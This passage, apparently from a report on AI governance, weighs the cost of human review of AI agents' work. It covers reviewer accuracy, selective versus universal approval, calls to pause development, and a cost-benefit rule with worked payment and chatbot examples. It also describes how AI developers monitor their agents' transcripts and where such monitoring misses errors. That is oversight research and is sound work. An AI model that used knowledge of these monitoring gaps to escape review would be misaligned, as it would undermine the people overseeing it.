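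The paper gives no dollar costs. At an assumed $50 a review, reviewing 10,000 audits would cost $148,000 with Sonnet 5 and $196,000 with GPT-5.4.

The 90% accuracy assumed for human reviewers is a guess, and the results depend heavily on it. Under that assumption, people had to review an average of 53% of cases across all agents and a range of targets. When Chatrath and colleagues lowered the assumed accuracy to 80%, the average rose to 76%, and people had to review everything for most combinations of agent and target. At the 76% target, Sonnet 5 would still have qualified with reviewers who were right 68% of the time, whereas GPT-5.4 needed reviewers who were right 80% of the time. An organisation should measure its own reviewers' accuracy before relying on such results.

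The share of cases for review also depends on the definition of success. In about 22% of runs, the agent made a serious mistake in how it reached its answer, whether or not the answer was right. Counting all of those runs as failures raised the average share from 53% to 70%.

Chatrath and colleagues also tried having people review every case that an agent called indeterminate, however confident the agent was. This slightly reduced the average amount of review needed, because agents were often wrong about such cases. The researchers had expected it to waste reviewers' time. A company that knows which kinds of question its system gets wrong can use that knowledge, along with the system's confidence, to decide what people should review.

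### Three positions on human review

Mitchell and colleagues come close to arguing that a person should take part in every consequential decision. Testing can't cover everything an agent might do, and people who check only its final output miss errors, so someone has to judge its actions while it works. But Mitchell and colleagues also treat expert attention as scarce, so they would let an agent act alone within set limits and ask for approval only when a decision needs human judgment. How much experts have to review therefore depends on which decisions count as consequential.

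Others would have machines do most of the reviewing and reserve people for selected cases. OpenAI and Anthropic already do this with their own agents, and at Anthropic people read about one transcript in a million. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports similar advice from security experts, as companies prepare to run thousands of agents. The best argument for this approach is that people do more good where errors are likely. Li and colleagues cite theoretical work by Agarwal and colleagues (2025), who find that the best policy leaves confident predictions to the machine and gives uncertain cases to people. Once the cases are divided this way, showing people the machine's prediction adds little, partly because they make less effort when the prediction looks confident.

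Supporters of selective review can object that requiring approval for everything causes approval fatigue, so many of the approvals mean little. Defenders of universal approval can reply that selective review misses errors the AI system makes with high confidence. In the READY test, about one in six of Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers was wrong, and no person would have seen those errors. Reviewers who handle only the hardest cases may also lose the practice they need to judge them well.

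A third position is that organisations shouldn't use systems they can't oversee, or should slow them down. In a 2022 paper on government algorithms, Ben Green warns that required human oversight gives false assurance when reviewers can't do the checking. Green argues that an agency should have to show that its oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

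Chan and colleagues give reasons to doubt that oversight will keep up by itself, though they don't call for a slowdown. A company that could afford to oversee its AI may decide not to because of the cost, and may use the time that automation saves to build more capable systems. Chan and colleagues also propose measurements that could show when to slow down. One warning sign would be a company using AI for more high-stakes decisions while people find more defects in the AI's work.

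The main objection to the third position is that not using AI can also cause harm. The four-layer system described earlier would find 62% of the letters that warn of a danger to life, while the department would find almost none without it. This objection is much weaker when people already do the job well, or when the AI could cause a disaster that wouldn't otherwise happen.

All three positions can be right in different cases. The rule at the start of this section tells a company whether review is worth its cost, but not whether to use the AI at all. For that, the benefit of each use, B, has to exceed the cost of review plus the loss that remains:

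B > c + p(1 − d)L.

Suppose an agent saves $5 on each payment it makes, but one payment in 1,000 goes badly wrong and costs $50,000. A $2 review of each payment that catches 70% of the mistakes is well worth its cost, because it prevents an average loss of $35 per payment. But the remaining loss averages $15 per payment, which is more than the $3 the agent saves after the cost of review, so the company would do better not to use the agent. Reviewers would have to catch more than 94% of the mistakes to make the agent worthwhile.

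### Ways to need less review

Changing what the AI does can be cheaper than hiring reviewers, and the simplest change is to have it produce fewer separate outputs. If 300,000 of a chatbot's million replies answer the same question about refunds, the company can write one answer, have an expert check it, and send that text every time. The chatbot could still misread a question and send the answer to the wrong customer, but it couldn't invent a refund rule. For agents, Mitchell and colleagues suggest reviewing a finished piece of work as a batch, so that people see related changes together instead of approving each one separately.

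Reviewing an answer costs less when it cites passages the reviewer can check. If a reviewer can compare a reply with one quoted paragraph instead of searching a manual, the cost might fall from $2 to 50 cents, and review would pay for itself at an error rate of 0.14% instead of 0.6%. But Mitchell and colleagues report that people can take the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. A program should at least confirm that each quotation appears in its source, so that the reviewer only has to judge whether the quotation supports the answer.

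Making actions reversible reduces the loss from errors that nobody catches in advance. Suppose the company with the payment agent holds every payment for a day, someone reports 95% of the bad ones in that time, and cancelling a payment costs $20. The average loss falls from $50 a payment to about $2.50, even with no review. The agent is now worth using, and a $2 review would cost more than it saves. The delay would help much less against fraud, because a recipient who is committing fraud won't report the payment.

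Some systems aren't worth keeping. The chatbot in the earlier budget example costs $80,000 a year in fixed costs and re-assessments, however few people use it. If each reply saves the company 50 cents after the cost of running and checking it, the chatbot has to send 160,000 replies a year to break even. Below that, the company should retire it or share its monitoring with other systems. The company should consider the cost of withdrawing the chatbot but ignore the money already spent on building it. If the chatbot loses $10,000 a year and would cost $25,000 to withdraw, retiring it pays off after two and a half years.
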